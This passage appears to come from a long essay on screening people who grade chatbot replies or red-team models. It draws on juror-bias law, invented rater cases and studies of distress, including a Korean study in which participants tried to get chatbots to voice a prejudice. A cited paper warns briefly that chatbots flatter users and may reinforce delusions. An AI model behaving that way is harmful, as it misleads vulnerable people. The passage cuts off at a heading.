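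A court usually needs every juror to agree, but a developer can combine raters' grades, which can reduce the effect of one person's lean. Suppose three people grade each reply, the majority decides, and each would flag a borderline reply 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority would then flag 21.6% of such replies. Replacing one of the three with someone who flags 39% raises that figure to 25.4%, so her nine-point difference changes the result by about four points. The exact figures would differ in practice because real raters react to the same features of a reply, so their grades are not independent. Combining grades does not help when most of the pool shares the same lean.

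The greatest difference between screening raters and screening jurors is that an employer can watch a rater work. A judge must predict how a juror will behave at trial from a few answers and the juror's manner. An employer can give an applicant 20 replies to grade, compare her grades with the rubric and ask about any that look odd. A rater can also skip certain topics and grade the rest, whereas a juror must hear every witness.

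Finally, jury selection is stricter in practice than the legal rule. Lawyers can remove a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, and the two sides can agree to excuse others. Before Maxwell's trial, 694 people filled in a questionnaire, and 114 said that they had been sexually harassed, abused or assaulted. Judge Alison Nathan (2022) gives the defence's figures in *United States of America v. Ghislaine Maxwell*. The two sides agreed to excuse 67 of the 114, and another 25 left after one side or the other objected. The remaining 22, or 19%, went on to questioning in person, compared with 33% of all 694. Nathan warns against reading these removals as findings of bias, because the lawyers had agreed to them and many of the people had said for various reasons that they could not be fair. An employer who copied court practice would therefore exclude far more people than the law requires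 courts to exclude.

### Actual, implied and inferred bias

American courts can remove a juror for three kinds of bias, which the Second Circuit set out in 1997. The three kinds differ in what a judge must find and in how much the juror's own assurances count.

*Actual bias* is a state of mind that would keep a juror from being impartial. A judge can find it only after questioning the juror, who may admit it or reveal it through their answers. One defendant in the heroin-money case was a bank manager who had split large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid a legally required report. A prospective juror had done the same thing about seven years earlier. He told the judge he could not be impartial, explaining, "I did it and you are telling me that I did something illegal".

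The equivalent rater says that she can't apply the rubric to a topic, or shows in her explanations that she isn't applying it. Hesitant answers are harder to deal with. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has treated them strictly. In *USA v. Bolandian*, Judge Kim Wardlaw (2026) wrote for a panel that overturned an insider-trading conviction because the trial judge had kept a juror who was unsure of being impartial. In *USA v. Colar* (2026), the court held that doubt about whether a juror had committed to setting his bias aside should have counted against keeping him. Criminal Legal News reports that in an earlier case, involving a man named Kechedzian, the court ruled that a victim of a similar crime should not have served because she would not clearly commit to being impartial.

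An employer has less reason than a court to be so strict. An honest person may well answer "I think so" when a less careful one says "absolutely". An employer can also resolve doubts by having the person grade a test batch of replies, while a court has to rely on what the person says.

*Implied bias* covers relationships so likely to sway an ordinary person that the judge must remove the juror, even if the juror promises to be fair. The main examples are relatives of the parties and victims of the crime being tried. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century list of grounds for removal, which American judges still quote, includes having a lawsuit pending against one of the parties. The category is narrow. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2012), the Third Circuit presumed bias in close relatives of the parties but not in a police department employee who merely worked with key witnesses.

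The nearest equivalents among raters are someone who is suing the developer, a close relative of the person whose product is being tested, and someone whose own conversation or photograph is among the items. The last resembles a victim of the crime on trial, but a rater who has suffered the same type of harm caused by someone else does not.

*Inferred bias* lies between the other two. When a juror discloses a fact that creates a serious risk of partiality, the judge may remove that juror but does not have to. The juror in the 1997 ruling had once run the payroll at a cemetery business, where for two or three weeks she drew the staff's wages with two cheques instead of one to keep each below $10,000. The judge removed her without asking whether she could be fair, reasoning that she might feel she was judging her own past conduct. The appeals court approved, but added that keeping her would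 not necessarily have been wrong.

Most raters whose past harm raises any concern belong in this discretionary category. Courts disagree about how readily to apply it to jurors. In *United States of America v. Julio Gonzalez* (2000), the Ninth Circuit overturned a conviction because a juror's traumatic family experience resembled the alleged crime and she had given equivocal answers about whether she could be fair. Nathan, by contrast, refused to infer bias from a juror's childhood abuse alone. She noted that she had once kept a juror in a murder trial who had lost a relative to murder, and she quoted an appeals court's view that barring all rape victims from rape juries would insult them and the jury system.

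Her ruling also shows that how similar two cases seem depends on how closely they are compared. The defence stressed that the juror and the women who testified had all been abused as minors by someone they knew. Nathan pointed out that the juror had been younger, that some of the women had suffered for longer, and that he had told his mother while still at school. Because almost any two cases can be made to look alike or different in this way, an employer should decide which similarities matter before looking at a particular applicant.

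### Four questions for an employer

The legal categories and the research on raters suggest four questions. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether using them produces better grades.

Whether past harm should exclude a rater depends partly on whether the criterion involves a fact, a rule or a reaction. Whether a reply contains a helpline number is a fact, and past harm is unlikely to make a rater get it wrong. Judging whether the chatbot encouraged the user to seek help for long enough means applying a rule, and a rater's personal leaning can cause errors. How upsetting a reply feels is a reaction. A survivor can't be mistaken about her own reaction, so excluding her as biased makes no sense, although the developer must still decide whose reactions to collect and in what proportion. The large 2021 survey found that targets and other people differed in their personal reactions,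 and differences in this kind of grade give the least reason to exclude anyone.

Whether a rater is excluded from grading an item should depend on how closely it matches her own case. If the item is her own conversation or picture, she should not grade it. If it merely shares a topic with her past, that is not enough to exclude her. If it repeats the particular method, relationship or wording she remembers, a second rater can grade it, or she can skip it without explaining why. The employer can describe the material and let her judge the match, which avoids collecting details of what happened to her.

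A present stake is a reason to exclude someone from grading, whether or not they have suffered any harm. The clearest example is a lawsuit against the developer, but a job with a competitor or a close relative on the product team also qualifies. Ongoing harm deserves similar caution. In *Burton v. Johnson*, a 1991 case that Nathan discusses, an appeals court found bias in a juror whose abusive marriage closely resembled the defendant's. The juror had lied about the abuse during jury selection and was still living with it during the trial.

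Departures from the rubric on trial items are the most direct evidence for excluding a rater, provided that the answer key is sound. If nobody with experience of the harm helped to write the key, a rater who has that experience may be marked wrong because she knows more than the people who wrote it. The employer should therefore ask for her reasons before counting a departure as an error, and compare her results with those of other raters rather than with a perfect score. Small batches can also mislead. A competent rater who is wrong 10% of the time will make four or more errors in a batch of 20 about 13% of the time, so a cut-off of four would fail roughly one such applicant in eight. She will make six or more errors only about 1% of the time.

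A current stake can be enough to exclude someone, so it makes sense to ask about that first. Otherwise, the decision should depend mostly on how the person grades the trial items. The type of criterion and how closely the person's past harm matches the material help show where to look for errors.

### Applying the questions to four invented raters

The table describes four invented people. Each has graded 20 trial items, on which other raters typically make about two errors.

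| Rater and task | Criterion | Match with own case | Present stake | Departures from the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman whose brother died by suicide six years ago grades self-harm replies | Rule: keep encouraging help until the user is safe | Same subject, but she was a relative and the users are themselves at risk | None | Two |
| A stalking survivor grades safety advice | Rule: advice must not leave the user less safe | Close: many users describe threats from a former partner | None | Five |
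| A victim of faked intimate images grades an image model | Rule: flag sexual images of real people, but allow ordinary swimwear | Close, though a different company's software made the images of her | None | Six |
| A plaintiff grades self-harm replies from the developer she is suing | Rule: keep encouraging help until the user is safe | Close: the lawsuit concerns such replies | Lawsuit | None |

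The bereaved woman should grade. She departed from the key twice, both times by marking the criterion as missed instead of "partly met" when a chatbot gave a helpline number once and moved on. After a supervisor showed her the wording, she accepted it and did not repeat the error in the next batch. Her loss may explain why she was strict, but the error was small and she has corrected it. She can skip any conversations that come too close to her brother's death and grade the rest.

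Two of the stalking survivor's five departures from the key concern replies that advised users to delete threatening messages. Once she explains the problem, the supervisor corrects the key, which would have stayed wrong if she had been excluded altogether. The other three concern replies that suggested calling the police. She failed them because the police ignored her when she called, although the rubric lists calling the police as acceptable advice. She may be right that the police often let victims down, and the developer should ask a specialist whether the rubric is too optimistic. Until the rubric changes, though, those three grades are errors. If she keeps failing such replies, someone else should grade them while she continues with the rest of the work.

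For the victim of faked images, all six errors are ordinary swimwear pictures that she flagged as sexual. A competent rater would rarely make so many errors, and chance is a poor explanation for errors that all go the same way. After the supervisor goes through the rule with her, she wrongly flags five more in a second batch of 20. She should stop grading that criterion and be told that the reason is her errors, which would disqualify any other rater too. She might still be good at a factual task, such as checking whether a picture shows a recognisable public figure. If the model under test had produced the images of her, she should not have been grading it at all, and no employer should risk showing her one of those images as a test item.

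The plaintiff should not grade the developer's model, even though her grades on the screening test were perfect. She had every reason to be careful on a test, and her later grades could affect a lawsuit in which she stands to win money. Grading the model could also hurt her, since the developer's lawyers might cite every reply she passed as evidence that the product was safe. Grading a rival's model is a less obvious problem, but if her lawsuit claims that other companies do better, those grades could also help her case. Once the lawsuit ends, she should no longer be excluded automatically, and an employer could consider her as it would any other applicant with a close personal connection.

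### Excluding people by diagnosis

Some researchers exclude categories of people without testing them individually. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental-health support. They recruited participants with diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, but excluded people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder or a psychotic disorder caused by drugs or medication.

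The participants were interviewees describing their own lives, and they were excluded for a diagnosis rather than past harm, so the study provides no direct evidence about raters. However, an employer might give the same reason for exclusion as the researchers did. They wrote that the excluded conditions are more severe and may involve "episodes of losing touch with reality", which could affect the reliability and comparability of the results.

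Comparability is a reasonable aim with only 20 participants, because a wide mix of conditions would make common patterns harder to find. The paper gives little evidence for the claim about reliability. It cites one source for the whole explanation and reports no test of whether the excluded people would have given less accurate accounts. The screening could not serve as that test, because nobody interviewed the people it excluded.

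The screening method also fits poorly with the reason for the exclusion. The researchers learned of diagnoses by asking applicants, so they relied on an applicant's own account to reject that applicant as a possibly unreliable source. They acknowledge that self-reported diagnoses may not match clinical assessments, but their discussion of limitations does not mention the exclusion. A diagnosis can also stay with someone through years of good health after an episode of losing touch with reality has ended. If the researchers were concerned about a person's state of mind during the interview, they could have assessed it.

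By excluding people with psychotic disorders, Purohit and Heuer also lost the participants most likely to have experienced firsthand a danger they describe. In their introduction, they warn that chatbots tend to flatter users and may reinforce mistaken beliefs in people susceptible to psychosis, and they later call for safety tests that take reports of delusions into account.

An employer considering a similar rule for raters would need to show that people with the diagnosis who are well enough to work make more errors on trial items than other applicants. Even then, many of them would probably grade as well as anyone else, and the employer could identify them with the same trial items.

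## Screening to protect raters and red-teamers from distress

An employer can use trial items to measure how accurately someone grades, but not how the grading affects them. The stalking survivor in the earlier example caught a mistake in the answer key, but she might still lie awake after a week of reading threats sent to other women.

Welfare screening therefore needs its own questions. A conflict form asks about lawsuits, employers, relatives and past events. A welfare conversation should begin with how the applicant is now, for example whether she is sleeping and whether the person who harmed her can still reach her. It should also describe the material plainly and ask what she would rather not see. (Many countries limit the health questions that employers may put to applicants, which affects when this conversation can happen.)

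The employer decides what to do about a conflict of interest because it damages the grades, but a rater's own view should count for much more when the work makes her ill, since most of the harm falls on her. An employer still shouldn't give a rater work that is plainly injuring her, and an occupational health clinician can advise on that better than a hiring manager can. The manager needs to know only the outcome, such as "no self-harm conversations until March".

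Health notes belong in a separate file because a supervisor who has read them may attribute a rater's harsh grade to her past when she had a good reason for it. Separation may also encourage honest answers. Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, gave 90 Australian officers the same questions about anxiety, depression, stress and trauma symptoms twice. The officers answered once for their employer and once, within six weeks, for university researchers who promised confidentiality. They told their employer about only 76% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers. The third of officers with the most symptoms disclosed 70%, compared with 84% for the third with the fewest.

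The employer's survey always came first, and answering it may have made some officers more aware of their symptoms before they took the second survey. The officers also already had jobs. Marshall and colleagues suspect that applicants would disclose less, but know of no study of soldiers or emergency workers that has tested this. If they are right, a welfare form that goes to the hiring manager will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

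### Red-teaming a model about one's own group

Red-teamers help produce the abuse they read. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that playing a malicious user can harm people's mental health in ways specific to this work, and that employers should treat the risk as a workplace safety issue. They look for protections in jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. Their proposals rest on those parallels, so they still need to be tested.

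*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study in South Korea, measured what happens when the abuse concerns the red-teamer's own group. Many Koreans assume that people who attended universities outside the Seoul area are less able, and call those universities by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. The study had 20 students and graduates of such universities try to get chatbots to express this prejudice.

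The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might involve offensive content, and 117 people responded. Applicants had to describe times when the stereotype had upset them, because the team wanted people with experience of it. They also completed a Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about symptoms after a traumatic event. The team excluded anyone who scored on the items for hyperarousal, a state of constant alertness. In this study, those items also covered disturbed sleep, numbness and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). This excluded seven people, who received information about counselling. The researchers chose their 20 participants from the rest.

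The same form selected applicants for their experience of prejudice and screened them for welfare, and these aims conflicted. Applicants had to show that the prejudice had hurt them without showing that it was still hurting them badly. Seven out of 117 is also surprisingly low for a rule under which any score counted, given that the items included something as common as poor sleep. The team may have applied the rule less strictly than the paper's wording suggests, or some applicants may have hidden symptoms to get a place.

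Each participant had a 20-minute introduction, then spent 45 minutes trying to provoke the chatbot and recording whether each attempt had worked. They then took a short break with a guided breathing exercise, before an interview and a debriefing. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full payment of $38, and they could get free counselling for a week afterwards.

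Distress rose despite these precautions. Participants rated it from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and the increase had a *Cohen's d* of about 1.08. In this study, d is the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person, so it shows how consistently distress rose but not by how many points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 people would have felt worse afterwards. Negative emotions rose almost as consistently (d = 1.00). Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47).

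Their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly, but a study of 20 people will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.47, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. The published test result implies a small fall of about 0.27, which could be real or due to chance.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and found herself accepting the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt and tense, drained or ashamed, or feared that their futures would turn out badly. With such a small sample, the true rate of such reactions could plausibly be between 9% and 49%.

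All five had passed the trauma screen, and their other answers would not have identified them either. Participants had rated how uncomfortable the stereotype made them, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). The five averaged 2.8 and the other fifteen 2.6. One of the five had chosen 1. He never got the chatbot to express the prejudice, but he was upset by what he had to write in trying. He described the shame of repeatedly presenting himself as inferior to get the chatbot to agree.

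The study cannot show whether the screening helped. Nobody who failed the screen did the task, so the seven excluded people might have reacted much worse than the others or no differently. An ethics board might reasonably refuse to let them do it. A safer test would be to check whether participants' scores on the rest of the trauma questionnaire predicted their reactions, but Kim and colleagues don't report that correlation. The study also didn't include red-teamers from Seoul universities, who might have found it unpleasant too to spend 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce insults.

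It is also unclear how long the distress lasted, because participants gave their second set of ratings straight after the task. Nobody later reported lasting distress, but the researchers relied on people to come forward. The results could also understate the risk to professional red-teamers on harsher topics, since prejudice about universities is a much milder subject than rape or suicide and 45 minutes is a small fraction of a working week. However, professionals may also learn to keep more distance.

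Many participants still valued the work. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Several took pride in exposing the chatbot's faults, and some were glad to discuss a prejudice they seldom felt able to mention. Turning them away for their own good would have denied them work they wanted to do and deprived the researchers of help they needed.

### Whether screening predicts who becomes ill

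The United States tried to screen out vulnerable people on a far larger scale during the Second World War, when it identified about two million men as likely to break down in combat. Opie, Brooks and colleagues (2020) report in *The usefulness of pre-employment and pre-deployment psychological screening for disaster relief workers* that most of these men later proved to be resilient and effective soldiers. Psychiatric breakdown was at least as common as in the First World War, and the army stopped the programme after General George C. Marshall became alarmed at how many men it was losing.

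In *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war* (2006), Rona, Hooper and colleagues tested the idea with modern questionnaires. They surveyed a random sample of the British armed forces in 2002, before preparations for the war began, and 1,885 of those surveyed answered the same questions again two to three years later. This showed how well the first answers predicted the second.

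*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a problem whom a screen flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the screen passes. An employer also needs to know how many of the people flagged have the problem, because excluding the others protects no one.

| Problem at follow-up | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who had the problem later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 24% | 98% | 27% |
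| General psychological distress | 42% | 85% | 39% |
| Physical symptoms | 36% | 92% | 68% |
| Fair or poor health, by their own account | 42% | 93% | 45% |
| Alcohol misuse (asked of about half the sample) | 32% | 93% | 44% |

For PTSD, these percentages correspond to 45 people flagged in 2002, of whom 12 had symptoms at follow-up and 33 did not. Another 39 people who had not been flagged also had symptoms at follow-up. The specificity of 98% is weak evidence that the screen worked, because 97% of the sample had no PTSD symptoms at follow-up and a screen that flagged nobody would have had a specificity of 100%. The results were even poorer for the 669 people who went to Iraq, though the numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. Only one of the 13 people flagged in that group had symptoms later, and 13 of the 14 who had symptoms later had not been flagged.

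Rona and colleagues concluded that this kind of screening would not have prevented later illness, but that it might be more useful if PTSD were more common. For example, if a quarter of 1,000 raters would react badly to the work, as in the Korean study, and a questionnaire predicted this as well as the British one predicted PTSD, it would flag 60 of the 250 who would react badly and 15 of the 750 who would not. Four out of five exclusions would be correct, but 190 people who would react badly would still start work.

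In *Predicting mental illness in soldiers*, a letter responding to the British study, Newton Ede and Goh (2006) objected that the study's conclusion was too broad because its results showed only that these particular questionnaires had failed. The objection is fair, since the questionnaires mostly asked about current symptoms, and a person can be well today and still be vulnerable.

Questions about a person's past predict distress somewhat better, but past trauma is one of the less reliable predictors. Opie and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of disaster responders. A history of mental illness was associated with PTSD after the work in ten of the 11 studies that examined it, compared with only nine of 17 for a history of trauma. None of the three studies that looked at past trauma similar to what workers encountered on the job found a link with PTSD.

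That last result is the closest to the case of a survivor who grades material like her own experience. It doesn't support the assumption that she is especially likely to develop PTSD from the work, but three studies of disaster workers are not enough to rule it out. A weakness of the review as a whole is that researchers in 60 of the 62 studies asked about the past only after the disaster, when people who had become ill might have been more likely to remember or mention earlier troubles.

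Opie and colleagues advise against using mental-health screening to select relief workers until there is better evidence. They recommend that a clinician carefully assess the fitness of anyone with a history of mental illness and that the organisation monitor their health, but they would not bar them from the work because of that history. They also note that an earlier review of emergency services found that workers with such a history were no more vulnerable than their colleagues, possibly because those services offered better support or recruited differently.

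Research on the police suggests that traumatic stress is hard to predict at recruitment partly because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. *Risk factors for posttrauma reactions in police officers* followed 223 junior officers for a year after an assessment during training. General psychological ill health depended mostly on stable characteristics such as personality, while symptoms of traumatic stress depended more on what happened to the officers during the year. It also matters when distress is measured. In *Does psychological screening at recruitment predict future health status*, police recruits' scores did not predict their distress at the first follow-up but did predict it at the second, two years after they joined.

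PTSD may also be too rare to predict. *Predicting post-trauma stress symptoms from pre-trauma psychophysiologic reactivity* followed police officers and firefighters, 99 of whom went through a traumatic event. The researchers had expected about 17% of such people to develop PTSD, but none of the 99 met the full criteria.

A closer comparison to people who rate chatbot replies is with workers who study other people's trauma on a screen or in case files, such as police who examine images of child abuse. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of such workers and others regularly exposed to traumatic material. None of the studies had tested whether screening before employment protected them. One Dutch study found no reliable link between how police family liaison officers had been selected and their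 level of *secondary traumatic stress* (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's trauma). The review's search terms covered content moderators, but content moderation is not among the occupations it lists. *Pre-incident Training to Build Resilience in First Responders* (Wild and Greenberg, 2020) likewise found no evidence that screening applicants works for first responders.

Screening has looked more useful when it leads to care. *Effectiveness of Mental Health Screening and Coordination of In-Theater Care* compared American soldiers bound for Iraq who went through a screening programme with soldiers who did not. The programme also coordinated mental-health support during deployment. Medical staff flew 0.1% of the screened soldiers out of Iraq for mental-health reasons, compared with 0.3% of the others. Soldiers were not randomly assigned to screening, and the study cannot separate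 the effect of the screening questions from that of the care.

Trials with existing employees in ordinary workplaces support the same conclusion. *Workplace mental health screening* (Strudwick, Gayed and colleagues, 2023) combined results from eight trials with 2,940 employees. When screening led only to advice or a referral, it had no detectable effect on symptoms. When the employer also gave people access to treatment, symptoms fell slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, and they excluded pre-employment screening. Even so, an employer has better grounds for using a welfare questionnaire to arrange support than for using one to reject applicants.

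### Protecting people who do the work

Most of the British personnel who had PTSD symptoms at follow-up had passed the first questionnaire. If the same is true of raters, any screen would let through most of those who become ill, many of whom will have no past harm to report. They need protections that don't depend on predicting who is vulnerable.

The least intrusive protection is to let raters and red-teamers choose their topics. An employer can describe each batch in a sentence or two ("conversations with teenagers about self-harm, some describing methods") and let them decline it without giving a reason. But nobody can foresee every reaction, as with the Korean participant who had said that the stereotype didn't bother him.

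Raters and red-teamers also need to be able to skip an item or stop partway through and still be paid. A rater paid only for completed items loses income by skipping one, and may carry on because she needs the money. The Korean researchers removed that pressure by paying everyone in full. Even so, only one of the 20 participants asked to stop early, although five had worrying reactions. Some participants saw enduring the discomfort as part of a duty to make AI safer. A right to stop is of limited use to people who believe they ought to continue, so supervisors should also suggest a break when someone seems distressed.

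Workers may also fear the consequences of refusing a task, and an outsourced newcomer may well doubt that she would be offered another. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or were closely involved in it. Some were outsourced workers, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience. The researchers list the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers among the problems that make testing less effective, and they trace these problems to organisations that resist change.

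Asking people to justify their distress can make it worse. In one study from the review by Brooks and colleagues, a law-enforcement employee who worked with distressing material told interviewers they had developed anxiety and depression after repeatedly having to prove their distress to managers, who still did not help. A rater should be able to decline an item with a click, and her supervisor should not see a count of her refusals when judging her performance.

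Limits on exposure make sense if traumatic stress depends heavily on what people go through, as it did among the junior police officers. The review gives no safe number of hours. In one survey it covers, investigators of child sexual abuse material had fewer symptoms if their agencies ran wellness programmes. Ample time off was among the helpful practices, but agencies that give generous leave may be better employers in other ways, which could also explain the fewer symptoms.

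Workers' enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much exposure to allow, since most of the Korean participants wanted a longer session even though theirs had left most of them more distressed. An employer could start with short sessions and collect the same 0-to-100 distress rating before work, after work and the next morning. A rise that has gone by morning is probably tolerable. If someone's morning ratings climb over two weeks, she should have less of the material or none for a while. None of the studies described here tested this scheme. The ratings should go to the person responsible for welfare, since people may understate their distress to a manager.

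Follow-up care needs more caution than it usually gets, because some kinds may do harm. After a distressing event, many organisations hold a *psychological debriefing*, in which staff talk through what happened and how they felt. Brooks and colleagues describe a study of Dutch police who had responded to a plane crash. Eight months later, officers who had attended a debriefing were no better or worse off than those who had not. After 18 months, the debriefed officers had more symptoms of hyperarousal. In another police study, debriefed officers had more symptoms a week after the event but not at six months. Officers who were already struggling may have been more likely to attend, so the debriefing may not have caused the difference. Still, the reviewers advise employers not to make debriefing compulsory.

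That advice doesn't rule out every conversation after a difficult shift. The debriefing in the Korean study explained the purpose of the research, told participants that discomfort was normal and gave them details of counselling services. Workers in several of the interview studies valued talking to a supervisor they trusted, although most of the statistical studies found no link between supervision and fewer symptoms. One found more symptoms among people who had supervision about how the work affected them, perhaps because those in difficulty had sought it out. Routine counselling, mindfulness and resilience courses showed no measurable benefit either, but the studies were few and mostly small or unable to establish cause.

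The better-supported option is quick access to treatment for people who develop symptoms, paid for by the employer and arranged without the supervisor's involvement. It should remain available after the contract ends, because some symptoms appear late and many raters work on short projects.

Some people still should not start. Someone who cannot sleep because of a recent assault, or whose abuser is still threatening her, has good reason to avoid conversations about abuse, and a clinician may advise her to wait. The employer can offer her other topics at the same pay and agree on a date to talk again. If she then decides to take on the abuse material, she should have the same trial items and the same right to stop as everyone else.

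## Asking about past harm: wording, timing and legal limits

An employer can ask applicants what has happened to them, how they are now, and whether they have a stake in the results. On stalking, the questions might be "Has anyone ever followed you repeatedly?", "Do you feel safe at the moment?" and "Are you suing the company whose chatbot you would grade?"

Conflict screening concerns a candidate's stake, and welfare screening concerns her present safety. The employer can learn how she grades from trial items, so it has good reason to ask about past harm only if it wants to recruit people who have experienced it, or to check later whether their grades differ from other people's.

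### Labels and descriptions

The question "Have you ever been abused?" requires an applicant to decide whether what happened to her counts as abuse. A woman whose husband read her messages every day for years may answer "no" because he never hit her. "Has a partner ever read your private messages without your permission?" requires less interpretation because it describes a specific act.

Specific descriptions also identify more people. In *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms*, Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues (2026) gave a World Health Organization questionnaire listing 13 forms of violence by a partner to health workers in Zimbabwe who had ever been married or lived with a partner. When the workers answered privately on a tablet, 39% said "yes" to at least one item, mostly because of emotional violence. An employer that excluded everyone who said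 "yes" to any item would lose a large part of its workforce, including people whose experience was brief or long past.

That study did not compare a label with a description. The closest evidence on wording comes from jury research and concerns people's doubts about their own impartiality, so it applies only loosely to questions about victimisation. In a telephone survey about a Kentucky murder case, described in The Jury Expert, callers read randomly chosen versions of a statement to 311 people who had heard of the case. Doubt was expressed by 21% of those told that they "would be able to put aside" their opinions as jurors, and by 52% of those told that they "might have some trouble" doing so.

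The researchers infer that about a third of prospective jurors hide their doubts when courts ask in the usual way. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a caller reads out. Agreeing meant expressing confidence in one version and doubt in the other, so this tendency alone would produce a gap between the two. Another version used "could easily put aside", which is a stronger claim than "would be able to" and should have drawn more doubt, but only 16% expressed any.

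In the same survey, only 4% of respondents doubted that they could assume the defendant was "innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt", but 22% did when the caller replaced that phrase with "not guilty". Agreeing meant confidence in both versions, so this difference is harder to explain away. About 50 people heard each version, and the two phrases do not mean quite the same thing, but people seem to give a stock answer to a familiar phrase. "Do you have any conflict of interest?" may also get a stock answer on a job application. Asking about a lawsuit, an employer or a relative gives the applicant something definite to check.

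### Hiding the subject of the question

Some researchers screen for survivors without telling respondents what they are looking for. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) wanted ratings from people whose partners or former partners had used technology to watch, harass or control them. They asked 1,133 people on Prolific about bad experiences with technology and did not mention abuse, because naming it might have prompted people to report it. They then asked open questions about what had happened and who had done it. From the answers, they identified 141 people (12.4%) as survivors.

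That percentage is ambiguous because the paper does not say whether the 1,133 screening responses include the 189 that the team removed after checking for inattention and AI-written text. If they do, 944 valid responses remain and survivors make up 14.9% of them. If they don't, 1,322 people responded and 12.4% is the share among valid responses. Of the 141 survivors invited to the main survey, 114 gave usable ratings and five gave responses that the team discarded, so about 22 apparently did not finish.

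The survivors rated chatbots' answers to questions such as how to tell whether a former partner has installed spyware. Four chatbots each answered 45 questions, and each survivor rated five of the 180 answers on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Two of the chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, are designed for victims of partner violence. The other two were general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced.

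Two researchers graded the chatbots' answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, checking them against about three trusted sources per question, such as guidance from domestic violence organisations. The authors disclose that none of them had experienced partner violence, though two had formal training in supporting victims. They left survivors to judge whether someone could act on the advice, believing that only people who had lived through such abuse could do so.

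On a shared sample of 30 answers, the two researchers' agreement was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both marked all 30 as completely accurate. Prakash and colleagues call the survivors' agreement poor. It was below 0.4 on a different measure, which compares how much ratings vary between answers with how much they vary between people rating the same answer.

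These figures do not show that survivors are careless raters. The researchers were judging the same facts with a rubric they had practised using, while the survivors were imagining what they would do themselves. Getting a separate phone plan is easy for someone who pays her own bills, but one participant pointed out that her spouse paid hers and would want to know why she was leaving the family plan. Two people can rate that advice differently and both be right. The study also had no comparison group, so people without a history of abuse might have disagreed just as much.

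The survivors did not find answers that the researchers considered faultless significantly easier to follow than the rest, or feel significantly more confident about them. Only 22 answers in the comparison were faultless, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between the survivors' ratings and the researchers' grades. The researchers marked 74% of Aimee's answers as unsafe, the highest share of the four, yet survivors felt most confident about following its advice.

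This does not show that survivors overlook danger, because they were not asked to grade safety, and advice that is easy to follow can still leave someone at risk. When participants explained their ratings, the researchers counted 72 mentions of the fear that an abuser would retaliate. Warnings about escalation were also among those the researchers most often found missing from the chatbots' answers. An employer that wants survivors' views on safety has to ask for them.

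### What changes when the aim is to exclude

Prakash and colleagues were recruiting survivors, so they needed to be right only about the 141 people they invited, each of whom had written an account that the team could read. An employer who used the same survey to exclude survivors would also need to be right about the other 992. A survivor might have been among them because she thought first of a hacked bank account and wrote about that. The pay suggests that the team expected the survey to take less than two minutes, which leaves little time to think of a second incident.

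Job applicants also have different motives from the study's participants. Participants did not know which answers would lead to the better-paid survey, and if they failed to qualify, they lost only the chance to earn another $3.50. Applicants who suspect that a history of abuse will keep them from being hired have a reason not to disclose it.

Hiding the purpose is also harder to defend in hiring. The job advertisement will probably mention the subject anyway, and rejected applicants can tell each other what they were asked. More importantly, someone who describes a bad experience in answer to a seemingly harmless question, and loses work because of it, had no chance to decide whether the job was worth the disclosure.

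An employer can avoid prompting particular answers without misleading people about the consequences. A form might ask about several kinds of online experience, with a note at the top that the answers are for research and will not affect anyone's work. If an answer can affect someone's work, the employer should tell them that instead. When asking about conflicts of interest, explaining the purpose also helps the employer, because applicants may then mention a tie that the form doesn't list.

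### Before or after grading

A question about a lawsuit has to come before grading if the answer will be used to exclude raters from the items. Questions about past harm can come before or after grading, but both orders have drawbacks. If raters are asked afterwards, the material may influence their answers, as it may have done in the large 2021 survey of online comments. If they are asked immediately before the first item, survivors may start grading with their own cases in mind. In the child-abuse jury studies, researchers reduced both problems by asking in a separate task, often weeks earlier.

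An employer who only wants to compare groups of raters can ask about past harm after the last batch of a project. The answer can then no longer affect who grades that project, although people who hope for more work may still be cautious. The question should describe specific acts, to limit how much the material raters have graded influences their answers.

A single answer can also go out of date. *Self-administered questionnaire versus interview as a screening method for intimate partner violence*, a randomised trial in Japanese prenatal care, asked pregnant women about partner violence three times. The screenings identified 80 women, 15 of whom had disclosed nothing the first time. For some, the abuse may have started later, and others may have needed time before they felt able to mention it. A rater's stake can also change after she is hired, for example if she joins a lawsuit or takes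 a job with a competitor. An employer should ask about such stakes again at the start of each project.

### Who sees the answer

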